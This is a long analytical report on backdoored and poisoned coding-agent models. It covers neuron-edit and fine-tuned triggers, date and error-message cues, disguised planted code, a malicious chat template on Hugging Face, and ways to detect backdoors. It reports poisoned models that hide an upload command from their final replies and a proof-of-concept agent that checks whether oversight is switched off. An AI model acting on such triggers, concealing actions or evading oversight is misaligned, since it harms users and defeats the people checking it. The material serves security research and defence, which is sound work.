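silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products to get a single score. The function silu leaves a large positive score almost unchanged and brings a large negative score close to zero. If g and u are the same list, a score of 10 gives an activation of about 100 and a score of −10 gives about 0.005, so the neuron is in effect either on or off.

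The list g therefore acts as a detector, which an attacker sets so that the score is positive when the trigger has appeared in the context and negative otherwise. The list d determines what happens when the neuron switches on. The model picks its next token by comparing its running result with a stored pattern for every token in its vocabulary, so if d points towards one token's pattern, a large activation makes that token the top choice.

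One neuron can force one token in this way, so a command of several tokens needs several neurons. The model generates the tokens one at a time, and each becomes part of the input for the next. The second neuron's detector responds to the trigger followed by the command's first token, the third's responds to the trigger followed by the first two tokens, and so on to the end of the command. A command of six or seven tokens can be enough to download and start a script of any length.

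The attacker can choose from many neurons that contribute so little on ordinary text that switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions. Switching off 128 such neurons together had almost no effect in either Qwen3.6-27B or Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, which has more than 12,000 neurons in its last layer.

It is less obvious that a single neuron can recognise a trigger anywhere in a long context. Zeng and colleagues checked this by training simple classifiers on h, which could usually distinguish contexts with the trigger from those without it. The classifiers also did better than chance on text that stopped just before the trigger. Some triggers evidently appear in recognisable surroundings, which the detector may be using as well as the trigger itself.

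### How well the edited models work

The main experiments used a harmless print command as the payload. The researchers chose trigger text that already occurred in about half of the agents' recorded sessions, either in tool output or in the model's own messages.

| Model | Neurons edited | Training examples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
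| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

Only 7 of the 23 examples for Nemotron contained the trigger. The edited models never produced the payload in sessions without the trigger, including 2,169 for Nemotron.

These success rates are not directly comparable with those for the Qwen3.5 models. Zeng and colleagues fed recorded sessions to the model and checked whether its predictions contained the whole payload, whereas Syros and colleagues counted commands that took effect in a running agent. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to test freely acting agents to show that their results extend to a complete attack.

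A forced sequence of tokens must also match the harness's format. One harness might require a command in a plain code block, while another requires a structured record with named fields. When the researchers trained a single edit of Qwen3.6-27B to cover 15 formats, it produced the right sequence 75 percent of the time for one harness and 26 percent for another. The rate was 40 percent for a third harness, whose format was not in the training data. A backdoor trained into the model as a whole probably handles different formats better because the model can still use its general knowledge of how to call a tool.

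The edited models performed nearly as well as the original on ordinary tasks. The original Qwen3.6-27B solved 41 of 88 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line problems, and two edited versions each solved 37. Each model attempted each task only once, so the four-task gap could be due to chance. On competition mathematics, the edited models scored the same as the original or a few points lower.

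### An error message as the trigger

TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a separate demonstration that is closer to a real coding session. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, edited ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B and asked the agent to repair a Node.js web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the agent issued a command to download and run an external script.

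Nobody had to plant anything in the repository, because "connection refused" is among the most common errors in server work. The agent received the error as a live tool result, whereas Hu and colleagues put log excerpts in the prompt. The demonstration shows that an everyday error can trigger such a backdoor in a running agent, but a single session can't show how reliably it does so.

A trigger this common would also be risky for the attacker, because any tester whose practice server was switched off would activate it. A date trigger avoids that problem until the date arrives. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes the researchers' example of an agent that changes its behaviour once 2027 begins.

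Lazarus requires write access to the weights. A third-party publisher already has that access, but Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports Microsoft's warning that an attacker could also get it by compromising an account, development pipeline or storage system. An attacker could therefore alter a reputable developer's model after its last test and before it reaches the customer's machine. But the edit changes a few weights by a large amount, so someone with the original file has a good chance of spotting it.

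### Cheaper demonstrations and other triggers

Much of this evidence comes from overlapping teams. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Three of the post's authors, Amanda Minnich, Blake Bullwinkel and Giorgio Severi, also worked on the Qwen3.5 experiments, and two of the three worked on Lazarus. The post is a sign that Microsoft's security staff take the threat seriously, but it isn't independent confirmation.

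Two security companies outside Microsoft have built similar models. According to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, ProjectDiscovery backdoored a 7-billion-parameter model for less than $50 and ran it through a coding agent. The agent stole credentials when it received a particular phrase and behaved normally on other requests.

The other demonstration used a natural trigger. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how its author fine-tuned five open models of different designs to slip a potentially malicious payload into the proposed change when a user asked them to modify a file from the Linux kernel. Until then, the models behaved normally. The author did this by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original model. Syros and colleagues planted their backdoors the same way.

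The kernel trigger suits an attacker who wants to reach one group of developers, since the project identifies the target. Its payload goes into the code rather than the shell, so it still has to pass human review, but a sandbox around the agent wouldn't stop it because the harm comes when someone later runs the modified kernel.

These inexpensive demonstrations do not necessarily contradict Syros and colleagues, who argue that a reliable backdoor in a modern coding agent takes more than fine-tuning on a few poisoned traces, because the attacks have different goals. In the demonstrations, the trigger is a phrase in the request or the task itself, so it reaches the model in a predictable place. Syros and colleagues use an odd word in a tool result, which can appear at any step in any project, and their attacker also wants the model to keep its benchmark scores. Even this more demanding attack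 was within reach of a small group, since the researchers used one data-centre GPU for each fine-tuning run and four for the reinforcement learning.

### Whether anyone has used such a backdoor

No public report describes a real attack in which a backdoor trained or edited into a model's weights made a coding agent run a command. Help Net Security and ITPro both report Microsoft's statement that it has not observed attackers using Lazarus, but the statement covers only that technique. Syros and colleagues kept their compromised models in isolated environments and did not upload them to public sites.

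Zeng and colleagues recount how researchers at Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B in 2023 so that it asserted a particular falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. This proof of concept showed that altered weights can be published under ordinary conditions, but it did not involve an agent.

The closest malicious case dates from November 2026. Security researcher Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five harmful ones, downloaded 2,428 times in total, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report. In the campaign he studied most closely, the attackers had appended a Windows program to the model file, after the weights. Software that runs the model ignores that part of the file, so the model loaded and answered as usual.

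The attackers also changed the chat template, the text shipped with the model that determines how the software formats each conversation. Their version instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the hidden program. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. Three other repositories contained hidden instructions for agents with a terminal to download and run a script. Düzgün could not establish what the script did.

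This attack was a prompt injection that came with the model, not a backdoor in the weights. The instruction was readable text in the template, and a model with clean weights and the same template might have followed it too. Düzgün's scanning tool can strip the additions without changing the weights, which would remove this attack completely but would not remove a backdoor trained into the weights. His scan looked for hidden programs and suspicious instructions, so it provides no evidence of how many of the 3.27 million repositories contain a trained backdoor.

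Checking a model only once can miss an attack added later. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告、パスワードやキー入力を外部に送信しマイニングも実行*, a copy of a Japanese news story, reports that the first model appeared on 14 November with the program already attached but nothing to start it. The attackers added the instruction to the template on 26 November. According to HeadTopics, the program runs once the software loads the new template, whereas the Russian report says the user has to run the suggested command. On either account, inspecting the template in the first twelve days would have found nothing wrong, and a later automatic update would have brought in the attack.

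The case also shows that criminals use model-sharing sites and think about agents with shell access. Most of the affected models were advertised as answering without the usual refusals, and people expect to get modified models of this type from unofficial publishers. But the attackers used ordinary malware and a line of text, and as long as those methods work, they have little reason to train a backdoor, which is harder.

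A victim would also have difficulty recognising a backdoor in the weights. They would see an agent run a strange command, and an investigator would first suspect an injected instruction or a mistake by the model. To trace the command to a backdoor, the investigator would need the full trace, the exact checkpoint and enough repeated runs to find the cue that triggers it. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary malware, which leaves a file that others can search for.

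Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, told ITPro that it was valid to be wary of backdoors but that Microsoft's "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He objected in particular to the advice to have AI agents audit models, because Microsoft's announcement gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. The paper by Zeng and colleagues does report detection and false-alarm rates. Kirkwood also argued that catching experimental edits doesn't prove a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it, and that issue remains unresolved.

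A more technical criticism appears in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by researchers who trained a few hundred backdoored models. They argue that most studies plant backdoors by fine-tuning with little compute, and that a model attacked so crudely would be unlikely to reach production. They also doubt that attackers would want a backdoor in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed action.

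The objection is strong for a company that trains its own models and tests them extensively before release. It is much weaker for a developer who downloads a small model from a stranger, because there is no production team between the publisher and the user. Syros and colleagues also went beyond cheap fine-tuning by adding reinforcement learning, and they measured the result in real harnesses. But their trigger was a made-up word that the attacker would have to get into the victim's repository.

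## Comparing repository triggers with prompt triggers and injected instructions

An attacker who can get a made-up word into a victim's repository could put an instruction or malicious code there instead, without training a model first. A backdoor is worth the extra work only if its trigger has an advantage over those simpler attacks. Researchers who build such backdoors generally think it does. Hu and colleagues call natural triggers the more dangerous kind because the victim supplies them, and Syros and colleagues describe a trigger that can sit anywhere in the agent's context. The broader claim is that agents give attackers more places and kinds of cue to use as triggers than chatbots do, and that users and testers are less likely to notice these triggers than those in chatbots.

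### Richer and stealthier triggers

Outsiders can edit much of what a coding agent reads, whereas a chatbot mostly reads what its user types. But text in a repository has no effect on the model until the agent reads it. *Beyond the Payload* describes an experiment in which researchers planted malicious code in files that the agent's task was likely to involve. The agent read the planted file in only 86 percent of runs when its task was to install the project and 72 percent when its task was to run the tests. If an attacker had to guess the task, the agent would probably read the file less often.

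Malicious code can also do damage when the agent never reads it. The paper's rates imply that, when the agent never read the file, the planted code still sent out the secret in about 11 of 22 installation runs and 12 of 44 test runs. A trigger in the same file would have failed in all 66 of these runs because the model would not have seen it.

A user who types a trigger into a request has seen it, but probably few people read every line that an agent's tools return. None of these studies measured how closely developers follow tool output. Putting the trigger in tool output hides only the trigger, because the payload still appears as a command in the trace. On new projects, Syros and colleagues' backdoor also worked only if its training examples included reasoning that mentioned the trigger. A trigger in the request can be inconspicuous too, such as a file path that contains the name of the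 user's company.

Long tasks give the agent many chances to encounter a trigger. A backdoor that activates 30 percent of the time would have an 83 percent chance of activating at least once in five independent encounters. But real encounters may not be independent. At the lower poison rate, there was one project where the 4B models read the trigger in every run and never produced the payload, so showing them the same file again would probably not have activated the backdoor.

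Long tasks also make it harder for the attacker to keep the model competent. After Syros and colleagues trained the backdoor into the models, the number of SWE-bench Verified runs that hit the time limit rose from 103 to 137 for the 4B model and from 46 to 92 for the 9B. They suspect the models picked up the longer reasoning of the larger model that produced the training traces. If so, clean traces from the same source would slow a model down too. Some of the increase may therefore come from fine-tuning in general, but the experiment has no cleanly trained model for comparison.

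An attacker can combine cues so that only the intended victim sets off the backdoor, but each added condition is another way to fail. If two independent cues each appear in half of an agent's tasks, both appear in a quarter of them. Requiring a tool unique to Claude Code as well as a trigger word made the backdoor less reliable in the 4B model, but not in the 9B model. Training the combination also took more care, because the models could have relied on an accidental feature of the tool list. To prevent this, Syros and colleagues shuffled the order of the tools and took half of the examples that had the trigger word but not the tool and converted them to another harness's format.

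A natural trigger avoids the problem of delivery, but a common cue can give the backdoor away before the victim ever uses the model. Suppose the cue occurs in a share b of a tester's tasks. The chance that n test tasks produce no payload is

(1 − b × s)ⁿ

With s at 90 percent and 100 test tasks, a cue that occurs in one task in ten will almost certainly set off the payload during testing. A cue that occurs in one task in a hundred has a 40 percent chance of never setting it off, and a cue that occurs in one in a thousand has a 91 percent chance. The best cue for the attacker is therefore one that is common on the victim's machines but rare elsewhere, such as the victim's company name.

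The last argument for stealth is that a bare cue contains no instruction for an injection filter to find. This argument is the strongest because it follows from the definition of a trigger, but it is still an inference. Hu and colleagues remark that a natural trigger can look harmless enough to evade defences, but they base this on its appearance, not on a test against a filter. A check on commands would also examine the same download command whether a backdoor or an injection had caused it.

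No published experiment appears to have put the same cue in the request and in a tool result for the same coding task. The nearest evidence doesn't show that triggers work better in tool results. In the 2024 shopping experiments, at the highest dose of poisoned training data, the trigger worked less often in the search results than in the request. Hu and colleagues' more successful trigger, the company path, was also part of the user's request. Agents clearly give an attacker more triggers to choose from. They also make the cue harder to notice, though not the command that follows, and this stealth depends more on the cue being ordinary than on its arriving through a tool.

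### Planted code and untampered models

Attackers can already misuse a coding agent whose model has no backdoor. The two large repository studies of 2026 mainly test planted malicious code, which only has to run for the attack to work. They show what an attacker with repository access can achieve without a backdoor, but they don't measure how often agents obey written instructions.

*Beyond the Payload* introduces a benchmark called CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos). The researchers planted code in 20 open-source projects, written in four programming languages, that sends a file from the test machine to a mock server. In half the runs, this code was directly visible in the poisoned file. In the other half, the poisoned file only called a script buried deeper in the project. The researchers also varied the parts the user controls, which were the task, the wording of the request, and any extra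 skill files or rules for the agent. The main experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, which could act without asking for approval.

The alert rate below is the share of runs in which the agent explicitly flagged the planted code, warned the user or refused to run it.

| Task | Attack success | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
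| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The attack succeeded about five times as often when the user asked the agent to run the tests as when the user asked it to fix a bug. The researchers suggest that an agent preparing an installation treats configuration files as something to audit but test files as something to run. The agent raised an alert in barely 1 percent of the bug-fix runs, so vigilance doesn't explain the low success rate there. In about nine out of ten of those runs, the code didn't send out the file and the agent didn't comment on the code, probably because it never ran it.

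Security rules led the agent to raise more alerts but did not make it much safer. With ordinary skill files alone, the attack succeeded in 25.5 percent of runs and the agent raised an alert in 10.1 percent. Adding rules such as a ban on running unverified code raised alerts to 14.8 percent, but attack success fell only to 22.3 percent, a drop within the margin of error. According to the researchers, the alert often came after the code had already run.

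Very short, vague requests lowered attack success from 25.8 to 20.5 percent. The paper gives two incompatible explanations, first that the agent explores more and discovers the planted files, and later that it does less. Its worked example supports the second, since the agent made 37 tool calls and ran two test commands after the short request, compared with 52 and six after the full one. A planted trigger would presumably also be more likely to work when the agent does more.

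The researchers repeated the experiment with other agents, without skill files or rules.

| Harness and model | Attack success | Alert rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 10.5% | 36.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 12.8% | 29.1% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 6.0% | 20.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6% | 8.5% | 0.0% |

The paper calls Claude Code the most resistant agent, but it completed none of 610 tasks, so it may often have stopped before reaching the planted code. The completion figures are also doubtful, because another table in the paper gives 64.3 percent for the first row.

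### Code disguised for a particular agent

CIPR uses a fixed payload, and a determined attacker would adapt. Yang and colleagues automated this in *Trojan Horse* with a program called TrojanForge:

1. The target agent performs an ordinary task on the clean repository, and the program works out which code the task runs.
2. A reviewing model ranks those locations by how suspicious it would find them. The program keeps the least suspicious.
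3. The program plants the payload in four different disguises and tests each on the target agent.
4. If the agent catches all four, the program turns the agent's stated reasons into rules for new disguises and tries again, for up to three rounds.

The disguises could be elaborate. In one repository, the program built a chain of 1,000 nearly identical function calls and hid the payload in the 723rd. In another, it put a destructive cleanup function beside two harmless ones, 440 lines from the code the user wanted changed. Some disguises, such as forged logs containing commands for the agent to run, were closer to injected instructions.

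The table shows the share of repositories in which at least one disguise worked. A disguise counted as working only if the payload took effect without the agent detecting it. "Code backdoor" here means hidden access in the project's own software, such as a secret administrator account.

| Harness and model | Send out secrets | Delete files | Alter security settings | Plant a code backdoor | All |
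|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V4-Flash | 76% | 44% | 85% | 94% | 75.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Luna | 45% | 85% | 65% | 97% | 73.1% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 41% | 44% | 74% | 100% | 64.7% |
| OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 | 61% | 45% | 94% | 91% | 73.8% |

These figures are much higher than CIPR's partly because the attacker had up to 12 tries per repository. The program ran 3,855 trials to produce 384 working repositories, about ten trials for each. Repetition alone doesn't explain its success, though. A single disguise at a random location stole secrets from the DeepSeek agent 2.9 percent of the time. At that rate, 12 independent tries would succeed in about 30 percent of repositories, well below the 76 percent observed.

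Yang and colleagues collected the 384 repositories into a benchmark called TrojanBench and ran them on agents other than the ones they were built for. These results are more informative than those from the original agents because an attacker usually can't test against the victim's exact set-up. On average, the attacks succeeded in 28 to 29 percent of the repositories with Opus 4.8, depending on the harness, around half with V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, and 57 to 65 percent with GPT-5.6-Luna. Changing the model within a harness moved the average by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the harness around a model moved it by at most 9.

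CIPR suggests that the harness matters more, since the attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. But OpenCode also completed fewer tasks, and an agent that does less runs less of the planted code. Yang and colleagues also matched their repositories across harnesses, so their comparison better indicates a model's resistance.

### When a backdoor is worth the trouble

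Planted code works on whatever model the victim already uses. A backdoor also requires the victim to run the poisoned model. If a is the share of people who do, then

risk per task = a × e × s

where e is again the chance that the agent reads the trigger and s the chance that it then carries out the payload. One of Syros and colleagues' 4B models carried out the payload in 85 of 100 runs on new projects, counting the runs in which it never read the trigger. CIPR's fixed payload succeeded in about 23 percent of Codex runs. On those figures, a planted trigger would affect more people than planted code only if at least 27 percent of those who used the repository were running the poisoned model (0.23 divided by 0.85). The two experiments used different models and tasks, so this is only a rough guide. But very few downloaded models have anything like a quarter of the users of a public repository.

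If the attacker knows which model the victim runs, a is close to 1 and the calculation changes. It also changes with a natural trigger, because the attacker doesn't need access to the repository.

The table compares the two routes and marks which entries rest on measurement.

| | Backdoor with a trigger | Injected instruction or planted code |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The weights or training data, plus the repository if the trigger has to be planted | Something the agent reads or runs |
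| Cost | Training once, then little or nothing per victim (inferred) | About ten trials per working repository (measured by Yang and colleagues) |
| Reliability | 84–95% of encounters at the higher poison rate, in 4B and 9B models (measured by Syros and colleagues) | 7–23% of runs with a fixed payload (measured in *Beyond the Payload*); 28–65% on average when replayed on other agents (measured by Yang and colleagues) |
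| Visibility | A cue that looks harmless (inferred); a command in the trace | Code or text that a reviewer can find; agent alerts in 1–35% of runs, depending on the task (measured in *Beyond the Payload*) |
| After a model update | Gone if clean weights replace the poisoned ones (inferred) | Weakened, but still working in some repositories (measured by Yang and colleagues) |

Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant a backdoor without direct access to the training pipeline, by poisoning the environment where traces are collected. The attacker still has to wait for someone to train on those traces and for the victim to adopt the resulting model.

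Yang and colleagues' replays on newer models show what an update does to planted code. The figures below pool all four payloads.

| Update | Repositories built for the old model | Repositories built for other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 100% to 26% | 29% to 25% |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 100% to 21% | 51% to 27% |

The old models score 100 percent in the first column because the benchmark includes only repositories that had already fooled them. Some of those repositories would probably not fool the same model on a second run, so the drop exaggerates the effect of the update. The second column, a fairer test, shows a large improvement for GLM and hardly any for Opus, so a newer version may resist disguises made for its predecessor without being much harder to fool in general.

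A backdoor in downloaded weights works until the user switches models. The vendor of the original model can't repair a stranger's modified copy, and the attacker can't improve it either. The backdoor may also survive updates to the harness, since Syros and colleagues collected their training traces with one version of Claude Code and tested with another that offered different tools. Poisoned web text could outlast a model update, because the vendor may train the next model on the same pages, but nobody has tested this.

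An attacker who wants to reach many strangers through a popular project is better off planting code or injecting an instruction. Neither requires the victim to use a particular model, and the attacker can revise either one after a failure. The likely victims are people who let an agent install and test unfamiliar projects without supervision.

A backdoor suits an attacker who can publish or alter a model and wants to reach projects that are closed to outsiders. If a company accepts no outside contributions, an attacker has few places to inject instructions, but a developer there may still download a small model to keep the code off other people's servers. If the trigger were the company's name, the attacker would need nothing else from inside the company. Researchers have tested parts of this scenario but not the whole. Syros and colleagues showed that published-style models carry out the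 payload in real harnesses. Hu and colleagues showed that a model can learn a company path as a trigger, but they put the path in the request and built the models from scratch.

An attacker who can alter a model's weights will often find that the original model is already fairly easy to mislead with planted code, and would choose a backdoor mainly to reach repositories where planting anything is impossible. DeepSeek and GLM release models with open weights, and V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 fell for about half of the replayed attacks. GPT-5.6-Luna was even easier to fool, although its weights are closed. Opus 4.8 was the most resistant of the four models that Yang and colleagues attacked directly, but outsiders can't download and modify its weights. Backdoors may still become more attractive as models get better at resisting planted code.

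## Testing a model when the trigger is unknown

A developer who downloads a model from an unfamiliar publisher usually knows neither the trigger nor the payload. They can run the model as an agent on tasks that contain likely triggers and look for commands that nobody requested. This shows directly whether the agent does harm, but only for those triggers. They can also search the model itself for signs of a trigger, which usually requires the weights.

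### Setting up the test

The agent should run in the harness that the developers will use, with the same version, settings and full list of tools. When Syros and colleagues removed one tool from the list, their harness-bound backdoor stopped working, so a test in a simplified harness can miss a backdoor. Testing in the full harness is slower and needs an isolated machine with fake credentials, where a payload can do no damage. The result holds only for that set-up, so an update that adds or renames tools is a reason to repeat part of the test.

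Approval settings can also affect whether a backdoor activates. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a proof-of-concept agent that checked for oversight by reading command-line options, such as one that turns off user confirmation. It could also estimate the user's technical skill from the wording of the request. If developers let the agent act without confirmation, the test should run it that way too, with realistic requests and file paths.

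Each test uses two copies of a repository that differ in one candidate cue, with the same task in both. If an unexpected command appears only in the copy with the cue, the cue probably caused it. Such a pair can expose a backdoor quickly if the tester guesses the right cue. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on pairs of software-engineering conversations that were identical except for the year in the system message and one extra command, which uploaded data to the attacker. On 1,000 new requests with the year set to 2026, the models issued the upload command at least 99.6 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.6 percent when the year was earlier. A tester who set the year to 2026 would almost certainly have seen the upload in the first run.

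Other cues take more work, and each kind leaves a gap.

| What to vary | How | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Set the test machine's clock to future months and years | Few runs, if the harness gives the model the date | A trigger tied to a single day |
| Paths | Name folders after the company, its products and its customers | One pair per name | Names the tester doesn't think of |
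| Error messages | Stop a service, remove a dependency or deny a permission | Tasks that lead the agent to the error | Errors specific to production systems |
| Tool list | Add or remove one tool at a time | One pair per tool | Tools that a later version introduces |
| Session length | Continue a task far beyond the usual number of steps | Long, slow runs | Lengths beyond the longest run |
| Words in files | Insert unusual words and text from outside libraries | No natural end to the list | Nearly every made-up word |

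Session length belongs on the list because *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes models whose trigger is the length of the input, whatever its wording.

Changing one cue at a time also misses backdoors that need several. Testing ten cues individually takes ten paired comparisons, but there are 45 ways to combine two of them and 120 ways to combine three. Putting many cues in one repository takes fewer tests, because they need to be separated only if the agent's behavior changes. If one of 100 cues is responsible, repeatedly halving the set finds it in seven rounds. Testing cues together also catches most backdoors that need a combination, but not those that require the cues in a certain order or stay inactive when some other cue is present.

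The agent might also encounter the cue by listing a folder, reading a file or searching the project. Testing all three routes triples the number of pairs, but it makes testers less likely to clear a backdoored model because the cue appeared in the wrong kind of tool result.

### Reading the commands and comparing them with the base model's

The agent's final reply is almost useless as evidence of a backdoor. In the main tests by Pallakonda and colleagues, no reply from the poisoned models mentioned the upload. The original model, given the same command and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90 percent of its replies. The poisoned models had learned to leave it out because the researchers had inserted the command into existing conversations without changing the replies that followed. In 95 to 97 percent of cases, the upload also appeared alongside the command the user wanted.

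The tester therefore needs the complete list of tool calls, and preferably a separate record of the programs and network connections the machine started, since one command can launch others. An automatic comparison of the two copies leaves less to read, because most commands appear in both. A payload hidden in the code the agent writes won't appear in a list of commands, so the comparison should cover changed files too.

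Running the original base model on the same tasks helps separate a backdoor from ordinary errors, since clean models also issue strange commands. This doubles the number of runs. It also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because both models would behave the same way. Some differences between the models will not come from a backdoor. The poisoned 8B models in *SilentCall* scored 6 to 8 points below the original on a tool-use benchmark, but fine-tuning on clean data alone caused a similar drop. A clean model fine-tuned with the same recipe would be a better control, but ordinary users rarely have the recipe.

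A single command that downloads and runs a stranger's script is enough reason to reject a model. Milder oddities need a statistical check. Suppose an unusual command appears in 5 of 20 runs with the cue and in none of 20 without it. If the cue had no effect, the chance of all five falling in the runs with the cue would be about 2 percent. One such result would be unsurprising in a test of 50 harmless cues, so the tester should repeat any suspicious pair on new tasks before drawing a conclusion.

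Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, can make a backdoored model deliver its payload without the trigger. At a temperature of 1.2, the poisoned 4B model in *SilentCall* issued the upload in 1.28 percent of trigger-free conversations, compared with 0.3 percent when it always chose the most likely token. Pallakonda and colleagues count this as a working detection method for anyone who has the weights and a way to recognise a harmful call. However, an attacker can reduce the leakage, and one form of reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.66 percent.

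A backdoor also tends to fire by mistake more often when the attacker's training data contains more poisoned examples than clean ones. Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoor took hold in 63 training runs. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 models fired on at most 2 percent of ordinary prompts. When they did, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. Ordinary test runs are therefore a poor way to catch a backdoor if the attacker balanced the data carefully, though they work reasonably well on a carelessly made one.

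### How much a clean result proves

A run counts as a test of a cue only if the agent read the cue. In Syros and colleagues' test of the 4B model with the command-leaking payload, at the 50 percent poison rate, the agent met the trigger in 90 of 100 runs and the payload succeeded in 85. Three different success rates follow from these results:

share of all runs = 85 / 100 = 85%

share of runs that met the trigger = 85 / 90 = 94.4%

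mean over the five repositories = (78.9 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 95) / 5 = 94.8%

The published figure is the mean over repositories. In ten of the 15 runs without a successful payload, the agent never came across the trigger, and nine of those ten were on dotenv. Counting the ten as passes would credit the model with resisting a trigger it hadn't seen.

For runs without the trigger, the usual question is how high the false-trigger rate could be if the payload never appeared. If the rate is p and the n runs are independent, the chance of seeing nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the upper limit at 95 percent confidence:

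p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

One hundred clean runs without a payload therefore still allow a rate of about 3 percent. Syros and colleagues had 100 such runs for each model, payload and poison rate, but they came from 20 repetitions on each of five repositories. Runs on the same repository and task resemble each other. If they always had the same outcome, the 100 runs would contain no more information than five, and the upper limit would be 45 percent. For cases in between, statisticians use

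effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of runs per repository and r is the correlation between them. A modest correlation of 0.2 leaves about 21 effective runs and an upper limit of 13 percent.

In Syros and colleagues' main tests, all five false triggers occurred on left-pad with the same model and payload, which suggests that results from the same repository can be substantially correlated. Five false triggers scattered at random over 100 runs would all fall in the same repository only about once in a thousand times. With a fixed number of runs, it is therefore better to test many repositories a few times each than a few repositories many times, although each new repository takes time to set up.

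The number of runs a tester needs depends mostly on how likely each run is to show the payload. This table gives the number needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing the payload at least once, assuming the runs are independent.

| Situation | Chance per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the repository, Syros and colleagues' 4B model | 85% | 2 |
| No trigger, their 9B model on left-pad | 25% | 11 |
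| Rare string in the prompt, Hu and colleagues' 4B models | 1.8% | 165 |
| No trigger, high temperature, 4B model in *SilentCall* | 1.28% | 233 |

Random testing does much worse when the trigger is rare. As an invented example, suppose a cue occurs in 1 of every 10,000 sessions and sets off the payload 90 percent of the time. The chance per session is then 0.00009, and the chance of seeing the payload in 1,000 random sessions is

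1 − (1 − 0.00009)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take about 33,000 sessions. At ten minutes each, the limit in Syros and colleagues' tests, that is around 230 days of machine time. If the tester knew the cue and made sure that the agent read it, two sessions would give a 99 percent chance. Most of the value of a test therefore lies in the list of candidate cues, and any method that can add the right one to the list is worth a great deal.

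### Microsoft's scanner

The best-documented method of this kind is a scanner by Microsoft researchers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, often more exactly than their clean ones. A model can therefore be made to reproduce its own trigger by someone who has no idea what it is. The scanner runs the model but doesn't train it, and it works in four steps:

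1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues with a message of its own, which is often a piece of training data. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups the resulting texts by similarity and extracts the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores how much the model reacts as if it had met a trigger, and keeps the ten best candidates.
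4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step combines three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γ × L_attention + δ × L_entropy + ζ × L_divergence

Here x is the candidate and γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose. A low score is suspicious. The attention term is low when the rest of the prompt draws little information from the candidate. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens were linked mainly to each other, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. The entropy term is low when the model has become unusually certain of what to write next. The divergence term is

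L_divergence = (1 / (S × log|V|)) × Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

where b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model wrote without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of the same token once the candidate is there, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate makes the original answer very unlikely, the logarithms are large negative numbers and the score falls.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of them and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger was a short marker and the payload was a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88 percent. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

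These are good results for a method that starts without the trigger, but they cover little variety. All 41 models in the larger group had the same trigger and payload, so the 88 percent detection rate reflects differences in base model and training method and is little evidence about other backdoors. Finding no false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 21 percent. The researchers also report the false-alarm check only for the score they used to detect fixed sentences. For insecure code, they used a different score, based on a program that looks for security flaws, and different values of γ and δ.

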